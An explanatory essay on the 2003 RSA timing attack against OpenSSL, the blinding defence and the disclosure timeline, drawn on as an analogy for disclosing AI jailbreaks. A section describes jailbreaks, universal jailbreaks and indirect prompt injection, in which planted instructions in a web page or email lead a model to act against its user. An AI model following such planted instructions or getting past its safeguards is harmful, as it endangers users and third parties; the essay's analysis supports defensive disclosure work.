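# What the 2003 RSA timing attack on SSL servers suggests for disclosing AI jailbreaks

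## How flaws are disclosed, and what counts as a flaw in a server and in an AI model

Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about a security flaw in a product, usually starting with those who can repair it and telling everyone else later. In early 2003 David Brumley and Dan Boneh, two researchers at Stanford University, disclosed a new kind of attack on web servers. They had shown that an attacker could work out a server's private key, the secret on which its encrypted connections depend, by timing the server's replies. Software makers switched on blinding, a countermeasure cryptographers already knew, within weeks, though many servers already in use got the repair late or never. People who find ways around the safeguards of AI models now face the same decisions about whom to tell and when.

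Much of the vocabulary of disclosure comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports between finders and software makers since 1988. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) defines a vulnerability broadly, which matters for AI. Under its definition, a vulnerability is any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one.

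### What a finder can do

Someone who finds a flaw can keep quiet, publish at once, or tell the vendor first and the public later.

CERT/CC considers it legitimate for someone who finds a flaw not to report it. The finder may be busy, the product may be discontinued, or the code may be someone else's responsibility. Silence saves the finder trouble and spares the vendor embarrassment, but it also helps any attacker who has independently found the same flaw.

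Schneier (2001) recalled in *Crypto-Gram*, a monthly security newsletter, that for years people who found flaws usually reported them privately to the vendor or to CERT/CC, which published them only once a fix existed. Vendors therefore had no reason to hurry. Some vendors threatened researchers, and many flaws went unfixed for years. Frustration with this led to immediate publication, or "full disclosure", which tells the people who run the software what they are exposed to and puts public pressure on the vendor. It also informs attackers, who read the same mailing lists.

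Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response center, based his whole case on that last point. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) named five recent computer worms and pointed out that every one used flaws for which researchers had published step-by-step instructions. Some of the worms' writers had copied the published code and even the file names. Culp also argued that publication did not scare users into protecting themselves, because vendors had released patches as much as a year before some of the worms struck and few people had installed them.

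Schneier answered that the researcher who publishes is not always the first to know, and that vendors tend to call a flaw theoretical until somebody demonstrates it. He also offered a way to frame the quarrel. Plot the danger from a flaw, $D(t)$, against time, and the "window of exposure" is the area under the curve:

$$W = \int D(t)\,dt$$

The danger from a flaw grows as more people learn about it, and jumps when someone writes an automatic attack tool, because people with no skill can then exploit the flaw. A patch reduces the danger, though never to zero. Advocates of secrecy want to limit how high the danger gets, while advocates of publication want to shorten how long it lasts.

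Schneier and Culp disagreed less than their rhetoric suggested. Schneier wanted vendors to get a few weeks' notice and thought it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use exploits, programs that carry out an attack. Culp had no objection to announcing a flaw, its effects and its remedy once a patch was ready. They disagreed about whether vendors would write the patch without pressure. Culp's evidence about uninstalled patches doesn't settle that, because a machine whose owner ignores patches is exposed under either policy. Such machines make up the long tail, the systems that remain vulnerable long after a fix exists.

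Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells those who can fix the flaw, gives them time, and then tells the public. The agreed period of secrecy, called an embargo, protects users only if the vendor uses it to work on a repair. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner agencies warn in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) that attackers may find the flaw themselves during a long embargo, and that leaks are more likely when an embargo has many participants.

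### The parties

The finder discovers the flaw and usually reports it. The vendor makes the software, or trains the AI model, and can change it. A deployer runs that software or model for others, often without being able to change it. In 2003, a bank with a web server was a deployer, and a customer typing in a password was a user, who could do little except trust the bank. A coordinator is a third party that passes one report to every affected vendor, so the finder doesn't have to identify them all.

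One organisation can hold several roles. CERT/CC gives the example of a cloud provider that is both vendor and deployer. It notes that such providers can often get a fix to most customers quickly, while makers of installed software must wait for each deployer to act. An AI company that serves its own model from its own machines is in the cloud provider's position. A retailer that builds a shopping assistant on that model is only a deployer. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has a copy that the vendor cannot update.

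### The rules in early 2003

People who found a flaw were not obliged to wait before disclosing it. Fisher (2002) wrote in *Security Proposal in Jeopardy* that anyone who found one, whether a criminal or a researcher, was free to publicise it however they saw fit.

The closest thing to a rule was CERT/CC's disclosure policy. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced it on 3 October 2000 on Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers published flaws, and it took effect six days later. CERT/CC would publish every vulnerability reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendors had a patch. It would publish sooner if there was evidence of active attacks, and later if the repair meant changing a standard or a core part of an operating system.

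CERT/CC (2000) argued that 45 days was already a hard deadline for a large organisation and that a shorter one would not realistically help. It also argued against waiting for a patch however long it took, because finders who saw no responsible publication coming often felt they had to go public themselves to make the vendor act. CERT/CC said it would never distribute exploits, since in its experience they harmed far more people than they helped. Schneier found it odd that paying subscribers got the information immediately while the public waited. The 45-day default remains in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, but a finder who never contacts CERT/CC has no obligation to follow it.

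A more general proposal had just failed. Steve Christey of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and Chris Wysopal of the security firm @stake had written it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards. *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) said that a vendor had to acknowledge a report within 7 days and should try to fix the flaw within 30. The vendor could then ask the finder to wait up to 30 more days before publishing details that would help attackers, so that customers had time to install the fix.

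Other provisions look well suited to what happened a year later. A vendor that knew of others using the same code had to warn them or tell a coordinator. A vendor was also supposed to search its product for similar mistakes, because otherwise outsiders would find them one at a time and customers would be overwhelmed with patches. A class-level fix removes a whole family of related flaws, not only the reported one. CISA and its partners still ask vendors to look for other flaws of the same class.

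Christey and Wysopal posted the draft on 15 February 2002. McWilliams (2002), in *Security Bug Disclosure Standard Dead In The Water*, reported its withdrawal on 18 March. IETF members had correctly objected that it did not deal with technical protocols. Other critics disliked the substance. Georgi Guninski, a Bulgarian security consultant, feared that vendors would use the standard to brand finders irresponsible and distract from their own faulty products. In a message of 30 December 2002, Christey (2002) admitted that even the most basic point, 30 days' notice for the vendor, had been controversial, because some researchers and administrators wanted less and some vendors wanted more. Ten early reviewers had sent 600 comments.

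The Organization for Internet Safety, an industry group whose founders included Microsoft, Oracle and Symantec, continued the work. But *OIS Releases Vulnerability Reporting Plan* (Fisher, 2003) dates the group's first public draft to June 2003, more than two months after OpenSSL, the main software project concerned, had published its patch for the timing flaw. According to OODA Loop's summary, the final guidelines again typically allowed 30 days for the repair and 30 more before technical details came out. So when Brumley and Boneh disclosed their attack, people in the field broadly agreed that vendors deserved warning, disagreed about how much, and had one working institution to turn to.

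### What the key does, and why one library mattered

SSL and its successor, TLS, are the protocols that encrypt traffic between a browser and a web server. The server has a public key, which it gives to anyone who connects, and a private key, which it keeps secret. *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (Brumley and Boneh, 2003) describes how a typical connection opened at the time. The browser generated random bytes, encrypted them with the server's public key and sent them to the server, which decrypted them with its private key. Both sides then computed a shared secret from those bytes and used it to protect the rest of the connection.

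The keys were RSA keys, and anyone who splits an RSA key's large public number into its two prime factors can compute the private key. A thief with the private key could do the server's part of the exchange, and so pose as the bank or decrypt sessions recorded earlier. In a timing attack, an attacker can work out the key from how long computations take, without breaking into the machine. Blinding defends against this by multiplying the input by a random value before the secret computation, so that the duration reveals nothing about the input.

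Few vendors write this kind of code themselves, because it is hard to get right and they can use a free library, a body of code that other programs call on. Brumley and Boneh attacked OpenSSL because it was the most widely used open source library for SSL. Most web servers found in internet-wide scans use it, according to Jančár's *The need for constant-time cryptography*.

The vendor statements that CERT/CC collected in 2003 show the consequences. Red Hat had shipped a vulnerable OpenSSL package with its versions of Linux. IBM's AIX operating system was not vulnerable, but a toolbox of extra programs that IBM offered for it was, because it contained OpenSSL. CERT/CC explained that version 2.0 of Apache, a popular web server program, needed a patched OpenSSL, while version 1.3 needed an update to a separate module. The makers of FreSSH, a remote-login program, wrote that their default product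 was exactly as vulnerable as the copy of OpenSSL each user had built it with. Products built on other code were not affected; Entrust's, for example, already used blinding. A shared library thus spreads a flaw to many products. One group of programmers can write the fix, but every product built on the library still has to incorporate it, and everyone who deploys those products has to install the update.

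### What protects an AI model, and what a jailbreak is

A language model's behaviour comes from training, and no line of its code separates acceptable requests from dangerous ones. Developers therefore add protection in layers. They train the model to refuse harmful requests and add safeguard classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests or answers and block harmful ones. On services they host themselves, they can also monitor accounts for patterns of misuse and suspend those responsible, which catches some abuse that looks harmless in individual messages. Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on refusal training and classifiers, including its warning that people can get around both.

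A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works for a particular request or topic, while a universal one works for a wide range of harmful requests. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak, and the problem is that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Such a fix may block only the reported prompt. A class-level fix, which blocks every prompt that works for the same reason, is much harder.

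Jailbreaks differ from prompt injection, though people often group them together. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model do something its developer forbids. In indirect prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in a web page or email, and the model follows them while working for the user, who may be the victim. An AI product can also have ordinary bugs, such as a login error that shows one customer another's conversations. A programmer can find and correct the faulty line, so the old disclosure process applies almost unchanged.

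Jailbreaks fit that process less comfortably. Security engineers traditionally ask whether a flaw damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. A jailbroken chatbot may leak no private data, alter no records and stay online, yet still give its user instructions that endanger third parties. CERT/CC's wider definition covers jailbreaks because they violate the developer's rules on use, which are a policy. A model's weaknesses can be easy to exploit, but they are often hard to identify precisely. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, attributes this difficulty to the fact that data, not a programmer's logic, shapes a model.

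Even the vendor can be hard to identify. CERT/CC once issued a notice that attackers can craft inputs that will be misclassified by any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's numbers step by step. A coordinator has no obvious vendor to notify about such a weakness, because the inventors of the method run none of the affected products and nobody keeps a list of those who do. Most jailbreaks do have identifiable vendors, since they work on named models from named companies. But when one technique works on several companies' models, no single vendor can deal with it alone. For this reason, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, classes universal jailbreaks as coordination problems.

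The institutions for disclosing flaws are also less developed for AI models than for servers. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Official bodies still see promise in the approach used for software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute have compared paying people to report safeguard bypasses to the disclosure of software flaws.

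Brumley and Boneh could state exactly what caused the flaw they found, and the remedy already existed. CERT/CC could identify the vendors and write to them. How far the comparison with AI jailbreaks holds depends on which of these features made the 2003 disclosure work and whether AI systems share them.

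## How the timing leak arose and how blinding closed it

OpenSSL's decryption code returned the right answers, but Brumley and Boneh found a flaw in how long it took. Its shortcuts saved more time on some inputs than on others, and the private key determined which inputs were faster.

### Decrypting with two secret primes

The owner of an RSA key picks two large primes, $p$ and $q$, keeps them secret, and publishes their product $N$ together with an exponent $e$. From the primes the owner also computes a private exponent, $d$. A browser encrypts a message $m$ by raising it to the power $e$ and keeping only the remainder after division by $N$, which mathematicians write as "mod $N$". The server reverses this with $d$:

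$$c = m^e \bmod N, \qquad m = c^d \bmod N$$

A toy RSA key could have $p=11$ and $q=3$, so that $N=33$, with $e=3$ and $d=7$. To encrypt the message 4, the sender computes $4^3=64$ and takes the remainder on division by 33, which is 31. The server decrypts it by computing $31^7 \bmod 33 = 4$. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and use the factors to compute $d$. The keys that Brumley and Boneh attacked had an $N$ of 1,024 bits, about 309 decimal digits, and in 2003 nobody had publicly factored an RSA number that long.

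OpenSSL did not compute $c^d \bmod N$ directly. It used the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result in number theory by which a number below $N$ can be rebuilt from its remainders modulo $p$ and modulo $q$. The server does one calculation for each prime, with two shortened exponents that it derives from $d$ in advance, and then combines the results:

$$m_1 = c^{d_1} \bmod p, \qquad m_2 = c^{d_2} \bmod q$$

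In the toy example, dividing 31 by 11 leaves a remainder of 9, and dividing $9^7$ by 11 leaves 4. Dividing 31 by 3 leaves 1, and every power of 1 is 1. The only whole number below 33 that leaves 4 when divided by 11 and 1 when divided by 3 is 4, the original message.

Splitting the work makes it much faster. Multiplying numbers half as long takes roughly a quarter of the effort, and the exponents are half as long too, so each calculation takes about an eighth of the original effort and the two together take about a quarter. Brumley and Boneh put the speedup at up to a factor of four and considered the splitting essential for any competitive RSA software.

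But the server now computes with the secret primes, and anyone who learns either one can work out the key. Paul Kocher had shown in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996) how to find a secret exponent from timings. That attack fails against software that splits the work between two primes, so Brumley and Boneh targeted the primes instead.

### Two uneven shortcuts

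Raising a number to a 512-bit power takes hundreds of multiplications. After each one, the software has to reduce the product, replacing it with its remainder modulo the prime, and long division is a slow way to do that. In 1985 Peter Montgomery found a way to divide by a power of two, $R$, instead of by the prime, which a computer can do by dropping binary digits. The software must first convert its numbers into a special form and convert the result back at the end, but over hundreds of multiplications the method saves far more time than the conversions take.

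Montgomery's method sometimes leaves a result that is too large by exactly one copy of the prime. The software checks for this and, if necessary, subtracts the prime once. Cryptographers call this additional step an extra reduction. The mathematician Werner Schindler had worked out how often it happens. If $g$ is the number the server has to decrypt, the probability while it works modulo $q$ is

$$\Pr[\text{extra reduction}] = \frac{g \bmod q}{2R}$$

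The same formula holds for $p$. Suppose the prime is 11 and $R$ is 16. For $g=10$, the probability of an extra subtraction is 10/32, or about 31%. For $g=11$, the remainder is 0, so the probability is 0 too. For $g=12$, it is 1/32, or about 3%. The number of extra subtractions therefore climbs as the input approaches a multiple of the prime from below, and drops sharply once the input reaches it. This makes the server's response time depend on where the sender's number lies relative to multiples of the secret prime.

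The other source of unevenness was multiplication. The test machines handled 32 bits at a time, so the software stored a 512-bit number as 16 "words". The method taught in schools multiplies every word of one number by every word of the other, which makes 256 small multiplications. Karatsuba's method replaces some of the multiplications with additions and needs only 81 if the software applies it repeatedly until it reaches single words. OpenSSL used Karatsuba's method when both numbers had the same number of words and the school method when they did not.

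An input just below $q$ is about as long as $q$, so OpenSSL almost always used its faster multiplication routine. An input just above $q$ leaves only a small remainder when divided by $q$, so most of the multiplications involved numbers of unequal length, and OpenSSL used the slower routine.

Just below the prime, the extra reductions slow the server down while Karatsuba's method speeds it up. Which effect is larger depends on the processor, the compiler and the numbers involved, but the two normally don't cancel completely. The remaining difference was about 0.05% of the total running time in Brumley and Boneh's measurements.

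Both shortcuts were standard textbook techniques, and OpenSSL's programmers had implemented them correctly. A reviewer who checked only whether the code decrypted properly would have found no bug in either.

### What the experiments showed

Brumley and Boneh tested OpenSSL 0.9.7, which left blinding off by default, on a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4 running Red Hat Linux. To study the leak separately from the rest of a web server, they first used a simple server of their own that decrypted each number it received and replied when it had finished. They randomly generated several 1,024-bit keys and recovered the factors of all of them, although one key required extra measurements for part of the prime. With their standard settings, an attack took 1,433,600 queries and about two hours.

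Brumley told OpenSSL's developers in a message that the attack took between 300,000 and 1.4 million queries. In the final paper, which Brumley and Boneh presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2003, the two ends of that range correspond to different builds of OpenSSL. The upper figure applies to OpenSSL compiled with its default settings. The lower figure, which is just under 359,000 in the paper, applies to a copy compiled with debugging support and no optimisation. Brumley and Boneh thought a more adaptive attack could use fewer queries in either case.

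They then tested the attack on two programs in real use: the Apache web server with mod_SSL, its encryption module, and stunnel, which wraps other programs' connections in SSL. With a single network switch between attacker and target, both programs leaked enough timing information to be vulnerable. Apache leaked more clearly than stunnel, although both used the same library. The attack still worked when they moved the Apache server to another building half a mile away, with three routers and several switches in between, because random network delays mostly averaged out over repeated measurements.

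The attack also worked between two programs on one computer. If a hosting company kept several customers' websites on one machine, the administrator of one site could have extracted another site's key. Virtual machines, which are meant to isolate programs that share a processor, did not prevent the attack.

A university campus is a favourable place for this kind of attack. Brumley and Boneh concluded that networks were vulnerable if their delays varied by less than a millisecond, and CERT/CC (2003) repeated that condition in its public note on the flaw. It added that an attacker would have to allow for the load on the server, and that the server might be more exposed when it was quiet. SSH Communications Security, one of the vendors whose statements CERT/CC published, pointed out that every query in the attack ends in a failed connection, so the attack is likely to succeed only if the server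 keeps accepting connections from the same source through hundreds of thousands of failures.

People disagreed about how far away an attacker could be. SSH Communications Security thought the attack feasible only over local networks or within a single machine. Weimer (2003), in *Enable RSA blinding*, a message to the developers of the remote-login program OpenSSH, denied that the problem was limited to local networks, asserting that delays usually vary more on them than on long-distance ones. When Brumley and Boneh later tried longer connections, an attack across a wide-area network needed many more samples, and one over a wireless network was impractical. The 2003 results therefore establish a serious danger from a nearby machine or from within the same computer, but they do not show that anyone on the internet could take any bank's key in two hours.

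Small changes to the code could alter the timing leak, which matters for the choice of remedy. When Brumley and Boneh inserted six instructions that do nothing into a test program, the timing differences changed markedly, and one reversed direction. Different compiler settings also altered the leak, as did a small efficiency patch they had written for OpenSSL, which the project had accepted for a future version. A vendor could therefore test a library, find no exploitable leak, and create one with the next unrelated update. Brumley and Boneh advised developers to use a defence that works regardless of the code's timing rather than rely on such tests.

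### How blinding works

Blinding leaves both shortcuts in place. It changes the number that the server feeds into them. Before decrypting an input $g$, the server picks a secret random number $r$ and computes

$$x = r^e g \bmod N$$

It then decrypts $x$ in the usual way and divides by $r$. This gives the right answer because raising $r$ to the power $e$ and then to the power $d$ returns $r$:

$$\frac{x^d}{r} = \frac{r^{ed} g^d}{r} = \frac{r\, g^d}{r} = g^d \pmod N$$

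(The USENIX paper has a misprint here, with $x^e$ where $x^d$ should stand.)

With the toy key, the browser encrypts the message 4 and sends 31. Suppose the server picks $r=2$. Then $r^e=8$, and $8 \times 31 = 248$, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. The server decrypts 17 and gets $17^7 \bmod 33 = 8$. Dividing by 2 removes $r$ and recovers 4.

If the same 31 arrives again, the server picks a new random number, say 5. $5^3 \times 31$ leaves a remainder of 14, which the server decrypts to get 20, and dividing by 5 gives 4 again. Although the sender supplied the same number both times, the slow calculation ran on 17 the first time and 14 the second.

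In the second run, decryption still takes longer for some numbers than for others, because the extra reductions and the two multiplication routines are still there. But the number being decrypted is now random, with the same distribution whatever the sender chose. An attacker who sends a number just below $q$ and another just above it therefore gets two sets of response times that differ only by chance. Collecting more times doesn't help, because the average no longer depends on the input. Brumley and Boneh's attack failed when they repeated it against Apache with a version of OpenSSL that blinded by default.

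Blinding protects against the whole class of input-dependent timing leaks in this calculation, including both known sources and any that nobody has yet noticed. Repairing only the multiplication routine would have left the extra reductions exposed.

Kocher, who adapted blinding from a technique that the cryptographer David Chaum had published for digital signatures, wrote that it does not provably prevent timing attacks. The average decryption time can still reveal how many 1s the secret exponent contains in binary, though not where they are. The random number $r$ must also stay secret and change every time, since an attacker might otherwise discover it by timing the blinding step. Kaliski, in *Timing Attacks on Cryptosystems*, an RSA Laboratories bulletin from January 1996, considered this last risk theoretical as long as $r$ changed with each operation.

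Blinding adds only a modest amount of computation. Generating $r^e$ and the inverse of $r$ from scratch for every decryption would be slow, so Kocher suggested squaring the previous pair. In the toy example, the values for $r=2$ are 8 and 17 (17 is the inverse of 2 because $2 \times 17 = 34$, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 33). Squaring both gives 31 and 25, the values for $r=4$. Each decryption needs two extra squarings and two extra multiplications, compared with more than a thousand multiplications in a straightforward 1,024-bit exponentiation.

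The usual estimate of the slowdown from blinding is 2% to 10%, depending on the implementation. Brumley and Boneh took their figure from a 1995 press release by RSA, the company that sold the leading commercial implementation, rather than measuring it themselves. OpenSSL's *Timing-based attacks on RSA keys* (2003), the advisory that accompanied the patch, estimated the slowdown at "a few percent". The two estimates are compatible, and a slowdown of either size would not have bothered most people running a web server.

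Kocher explained in 1996 why the obvious alternative, making every decryption take the same time, is hard. Compilers, memory caches and individual processor instructions all introduce timing variations that the programmer did not intend, and every operation has to take as long as the slowest one. Brumley and Boneh gave the example of a programmer who makes the software carry out a dummy subtraction whenever it does not need a real one. A compiler might delete that step because nothing uses the result.

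Random delays are weaker still, because an attacker can average them out. Kocher calculated that the number of measurements an attacker needs grows roughly with the square of the added noise. If 1,000 measurements suffice when timings typically vary by 10 milliseconds, random delays that vary by a second raise the requirement to about 10 million. Kocher did not consider that an adequate margin, and pausing for several seconds on every connection would have driven away most of a server's visitors.

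### Why the defence was off

Blinding had been public knowledge for more than seven years when Brumley and Boneh attacked OpenSSL. Kocher's timing attack reached the newspapers in December 1995, and the company RSA responded at once. In a post that month to Cypherpunks, a mailing list for cryptographers and privacy activists, Lars Johansson quoted the company's answer to customers who wondered whether someone had broken the RSA algorithm. The company called the attack "academically interesting" and easy to defend against, credited the defence to Ron Rivest, one of the algorithm's inventors, and gave its formula.

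The main reason for inaction was a belief that timing attacks threatened only smartcards, which have a chip that holds a secret key. An attacker can put such a card in their own reader and time it while it does nothing else. Its slow processor makes the timing differences large. A web server is across a network and has many other jobs to do. According to Brumley and Boneh, people generally believed that those jobs would mask the decryption times and that common RSA optimisations also protected the server.

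The belief began to form within days of Kocher's announcement. On 14 December 1995, Phill Hallam-Baker, then at the World Wide Web Consortium, wrote to the same list that randomness in the network "probably hides the timing of the cryptography" and that smartcards were the likelier target. Hallam-Baker said "probably" because the maths books were not to hand, and suggested that measurements of real networks might show the attack to be infeasible. Brumley and Boneh later made such measurements on their own campus network and found that the attack was feasible there.

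Some evidence supported the belief. Kocher had described attacks on RSA with the two optimisations as "currently theoretical", and the timing attacks researchers carried out over the next few years were on smartcards and similar devices. Both known attacks on RSA failed against OpenSSL in practice, so Brumley and Boneh had to devise a new one.

Still, experts had warned about networked systems as well as smartcards. In his 1996 paper, Kocher listed network-based systems among those potentially at risk and said that a direct attack on the two primes would be particularly important. Kaliski was more explicit. He named SSL and smartcards as being at the greatest risk and pointed out that an attacker could average away transmission delays. His warning fairly described what happened seven years later, but it did not include a working attack. Most commercial vendors had also typically dismissed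 such timing channels as insignificant, according to a December 1995 IEEE news item, *Timing Channel Threatens RSA Security*.

Netscape told CERT/CC that its cryptographic libraries had used blinding since 1997, so its products were safe in 2003. RSA's own SSL library blinded by default, but developers who used its general-purpose library had to switch blinding on. The free library libgcrypt had no defence.

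OpenSSL included code for blinding but left it off. The function that enables it came from SSLeay, the library from which OpenSSL grew, according to OpenSSL's manual page *RSA_blinding_on*. The page also states that blinding "must be used" wherever attackers can measure the time of RSA operations. But programmers normally made encrypted web connections through OpenSSL's SSL functions, which performed the RSA step internally, and Brumley could find no way to enable blinding from there. OpenSSL's developers conceded in their advisory that it was "not easily possible". Even an Apache server administrator who had learned of timing attacks from Kocher's paper had no setting to turn blinding on.

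A smaller technical obstacle was that blinding needs unpredictable random numbers, and the old function required the program to have set up its random number generator first. OpenSSL's developers removed that requirement in a change titled *make sure RSA blinding works when the PRNG is not properly seeded*, which let the software fall back on the secret exponent as a source of unpredictability. They reasoned that blinding would be pointless if an attacker could predict the exponent.

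Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland who wrote the cryptlib library, had offered blinding as an option. In *Brumley & Boneh timing attack on OpenSSL*, Gutmann (2003) recalled that the code had been available for about three years and nobody had used it, so he disconnected it. Asked whether people did not use such defences because of concern about speed or because of ignorance, he leaned strongly towards "general ignorance".

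Gutmann also made the best case for leaving blinding optional in a later message, forwarded to the same cryptography list as *Brumley & Boneh timing attack on OpenSSL (fwd)* (Leitl, 2003). One cryptlib customer ran it on a small embedded processor that needed 10 to 15 seconds to set up each connection. At 15 seconds each, 1.5 million queries would have kept the device fully occupied for about eight and a half months, and other machines that regularly polled it would have detected this. Another customer's mainframe was so short of computing power that it left the traffic unencrypted, and about a hundred connection attempts would have set off alarms. Blinding would have noticeably slowed these systems, which users already found too slow, to prevent an attack that was barely feasible on them.

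That argument is sound for the machines Gutmann described, but not for an ordinary web server, which could answer 200 queries a second and spare a few percent of its time. The lack of requests also didn't show that nobody needed the defence. The people who would have benefited most ran web servers, had probably never heard of timing attacks, and relied on their software's defaults.

OpenSSL's patch changed blinding from off to on by default. Programmers could still turn it off, but the developers advised against doing so in most cases. David Wagner, a cryptographer at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted other libraries to go further and enable such defences by default wherever they do a lengthy computation with a long-lived secret (*Brumley & Boneh timing attack on OpenSSL*, Wagner, 2003). He said he might do so even for digital signatures, where the attacker has much less control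 over the input, although he could not see how an attack on them would work.

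## The disclosure of February to June 2003, day by day

On 11 February 2003 CERT/CC told six makers of cryptographic software about the attack: OpenSSL, Netscape, Microsoft, RSA Security, and the developers of cryptlib and libgcrypt. Brumley and Boneh had reported the attack to CERT/CC and let CERT/CC contact the vendors. CERT/CC later published the dates and each vendor's reply in its note on the flaw, VU#997481.

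The developer of Crypto++, another library, learned of the attack on 25 February, and Sun Microsystems on 28 February. On 12 March, CERT/CC notified 96 vendors, among them Apple, Red Hat, Cisco and the Apache project. The paper was public the next day. The first six to be notified had 30 days' notice, while most makers of finished products had one day, or two by CERT/CC's publication date of 14 March.

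Telling library makers first made sense, since the makers of Apache or Red Hat Linux could do little until OpenSSL had a patch. A small group is also more likely to keep a secret, and this one apparently did for a month. Netscape and Microsoft reported they were not vulnerable, and RSA Security's SSL library already used blinding. But the other three, OpenSSL, libgcrypt and cryptlib, were vulnerable, and none of them had released a fix by the time the paper appeared. OpenSSL released its patch four days later. The libgcrypt developers were still working on a solution in late March, and the cryptlib developers promised only to make blinding easier to select in future versions.

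It is unclear what OpenSSL's developers did with their 30 days. The patched files are timestamped 16 March, so the developers finished the work after publication. They had other security problems at the time, including a different timing weakness, for which they had published an advisory on 19 February. When Brumley wrote to their mailing list, he told them only that it was "possible" they had already heard from CERT/CC.

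### Publication, 13 and 14 March

Brumley (2003) announced the attack on Bugtraq in *Vulnerability in OpenSSL*, which linked to the full paper. The message was sent from California at 15:59:59 on 13 March, one second before midnight GMT, which may be why some records date the disclosure to the 13th and others to the 14th. Brumley warned that OpenSSL and libraries derived from it were vulnerable, but said Mozilla's library was safe because it used blinding. Brumley also thought Crypto++ was safe in practice. Its developer was more cautious and advised users to upgrade to version 5.1, which added blinding, if an outsider could observe their decryption times.

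Brumley also wrote to the users of mod_ssl, the Apache module that he and Boneh had attacked. Five hours after the Bugtraq announcement, Chris Wysopal, co-author of the failed IETF proposal, forwarded the abstract and link to another security list (Wysopal 2003, *OpenSSL Private Key Disclosure*). Brumley and Boneh also publicised the paper on the technology news site Slashdot, with a short summary in *Remote RSA Timing Attacks Practical*. Some readers there asked whether this was the flaw that OpenSSL had fixed in February, and an administrator who assumed it was would have ignored the new warning.

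It is unclear whether Brumley and Boneh agreed the publication date with CERT/CC. They wrote in their messages that they had notified CERT/CC "about a month ago", but they didn't mention an agreed date, and neither did CERT/CC in its note. The mass mailing on 12 March suggests that CERT/CC knew the paper was about to appear. But CERT/CC had no public note ready and OpenSSL had no patch, and a jointly chosen date would normally have allowed time for both. The evidence fits the researchers choosing the date and CERT/CC learning of it late, though I have little confidence in that explanation.

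CERT/CC's default 45-day period, counted from 11 February, would have ended on 28 March, 15 days after the paper came out. The researchers did not have to follow that policy. They gave 30 days, which matched the repair time in the IETF proposal, but did not add the further wait it allowed before details appeared. Details of the attack were public for more than three days before OpenSSL offered a patch.

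### The leak, 15 and 16 March

On the evening of Saturday 15 March, 51 hours after Brumley's announcement, an anonymous person leaked the confidential draft of CERT/CC's note by posting it to Full Disclosure, a mailing list that published flaws without delay. *Timing attack against RSA private keys* (hack4life, 2003) still carried the draft's heading, "NOT FOR PUBLIC DISTRIBUTION".

The draft gave attackers almost nothing new. CERT/CC had written it in February, when the experiments it described covered only a simplified model of a web server, and it called attacks on real servers only feasible. By 15 March, Brumley had already announced success against Apache. The draft also had an inequality sign reversed, which implied that the attack needed network delays that varied by more than a millisecond. The public note corrected this to less than a millisecond.

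The same person leaked two other drafts that weekend, and those did more damage. One described a weakness in Kerberos, a system for proving identity on a network. The MIT researchers who found it had not planned to publish until June. One of them asked the list's moderator to remove the paper from the archive, but the moderator refused. The other draft described a flaw in a Sun software library used in many Unix systems. *Leaked Bug Alerts Cause a Stir* (McWilliams, 2003) reports that Riley Hassell of the security firm eEye had found the flaw and agreed to keep it secret for several weeks while vendors prepared patches. *CERT, Feds Consider New Reporting Process* (Fisher, 2003) dates the official Kerberos advisory and patch to 17 March and the Sun advisory to 19 March.

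Shawn Hernan, who led vulnerability handling at CERT/CC, told Fisher that the text came directly from messages to vendors, and estimated that about 50 vendors had received all three reports. He told McWilliams that an intruder might have broken into a vendor's system. eWeek's *More CERT Documents Leaked* reported that CERT officials believed somebody had leaked the documents deliberately. Either way, CERT/CC had little hope of identifying the person, who used an encrypted, anonymous email service.

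The draft appeared in public three days after CERT/CC widened the group from eight vendors to more than a hundred. Either a new or an early recipient could have leaked it, but the wider mailing greatly increased the number of people who could, and some of them had no use for the information. At least five recipients replied that their products did not use RSA. One was adns, a program for looking up internet addresses, which contains no cryptography.

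Wysopal told McWilliams that the flow of unpublished reports was "a juicy and obvious target", because emails between CERT/CC and vendors often included exploit details that the public versions left out. In June the same person published a report on a flaw in PDF readers, which CERT officials again traced to a message for vendors, according to eWeek's *CERT Seeks Source of Adobe PDF Flaw Leak*. CERT/CC therefore had a lasting problem with its distribution list, although the researchers themselves had ended the secrecy around the timing attack.

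### The patch and the public note, 17 to 25 March

At 08:47 Greenwich time on Monday 17 March, Ben Laurie of the OpenSSL team sent the advisory with a patch of about two kilobytes. Laurie (2003) wrote in *Timing Attack on OpenSSL*, "I expect a release to follow shortly." The release came 24 days later. Until then, administrators could patch OpenSSL's source code and rebuild it themselves, or wait for their operating system's supplier to do so.

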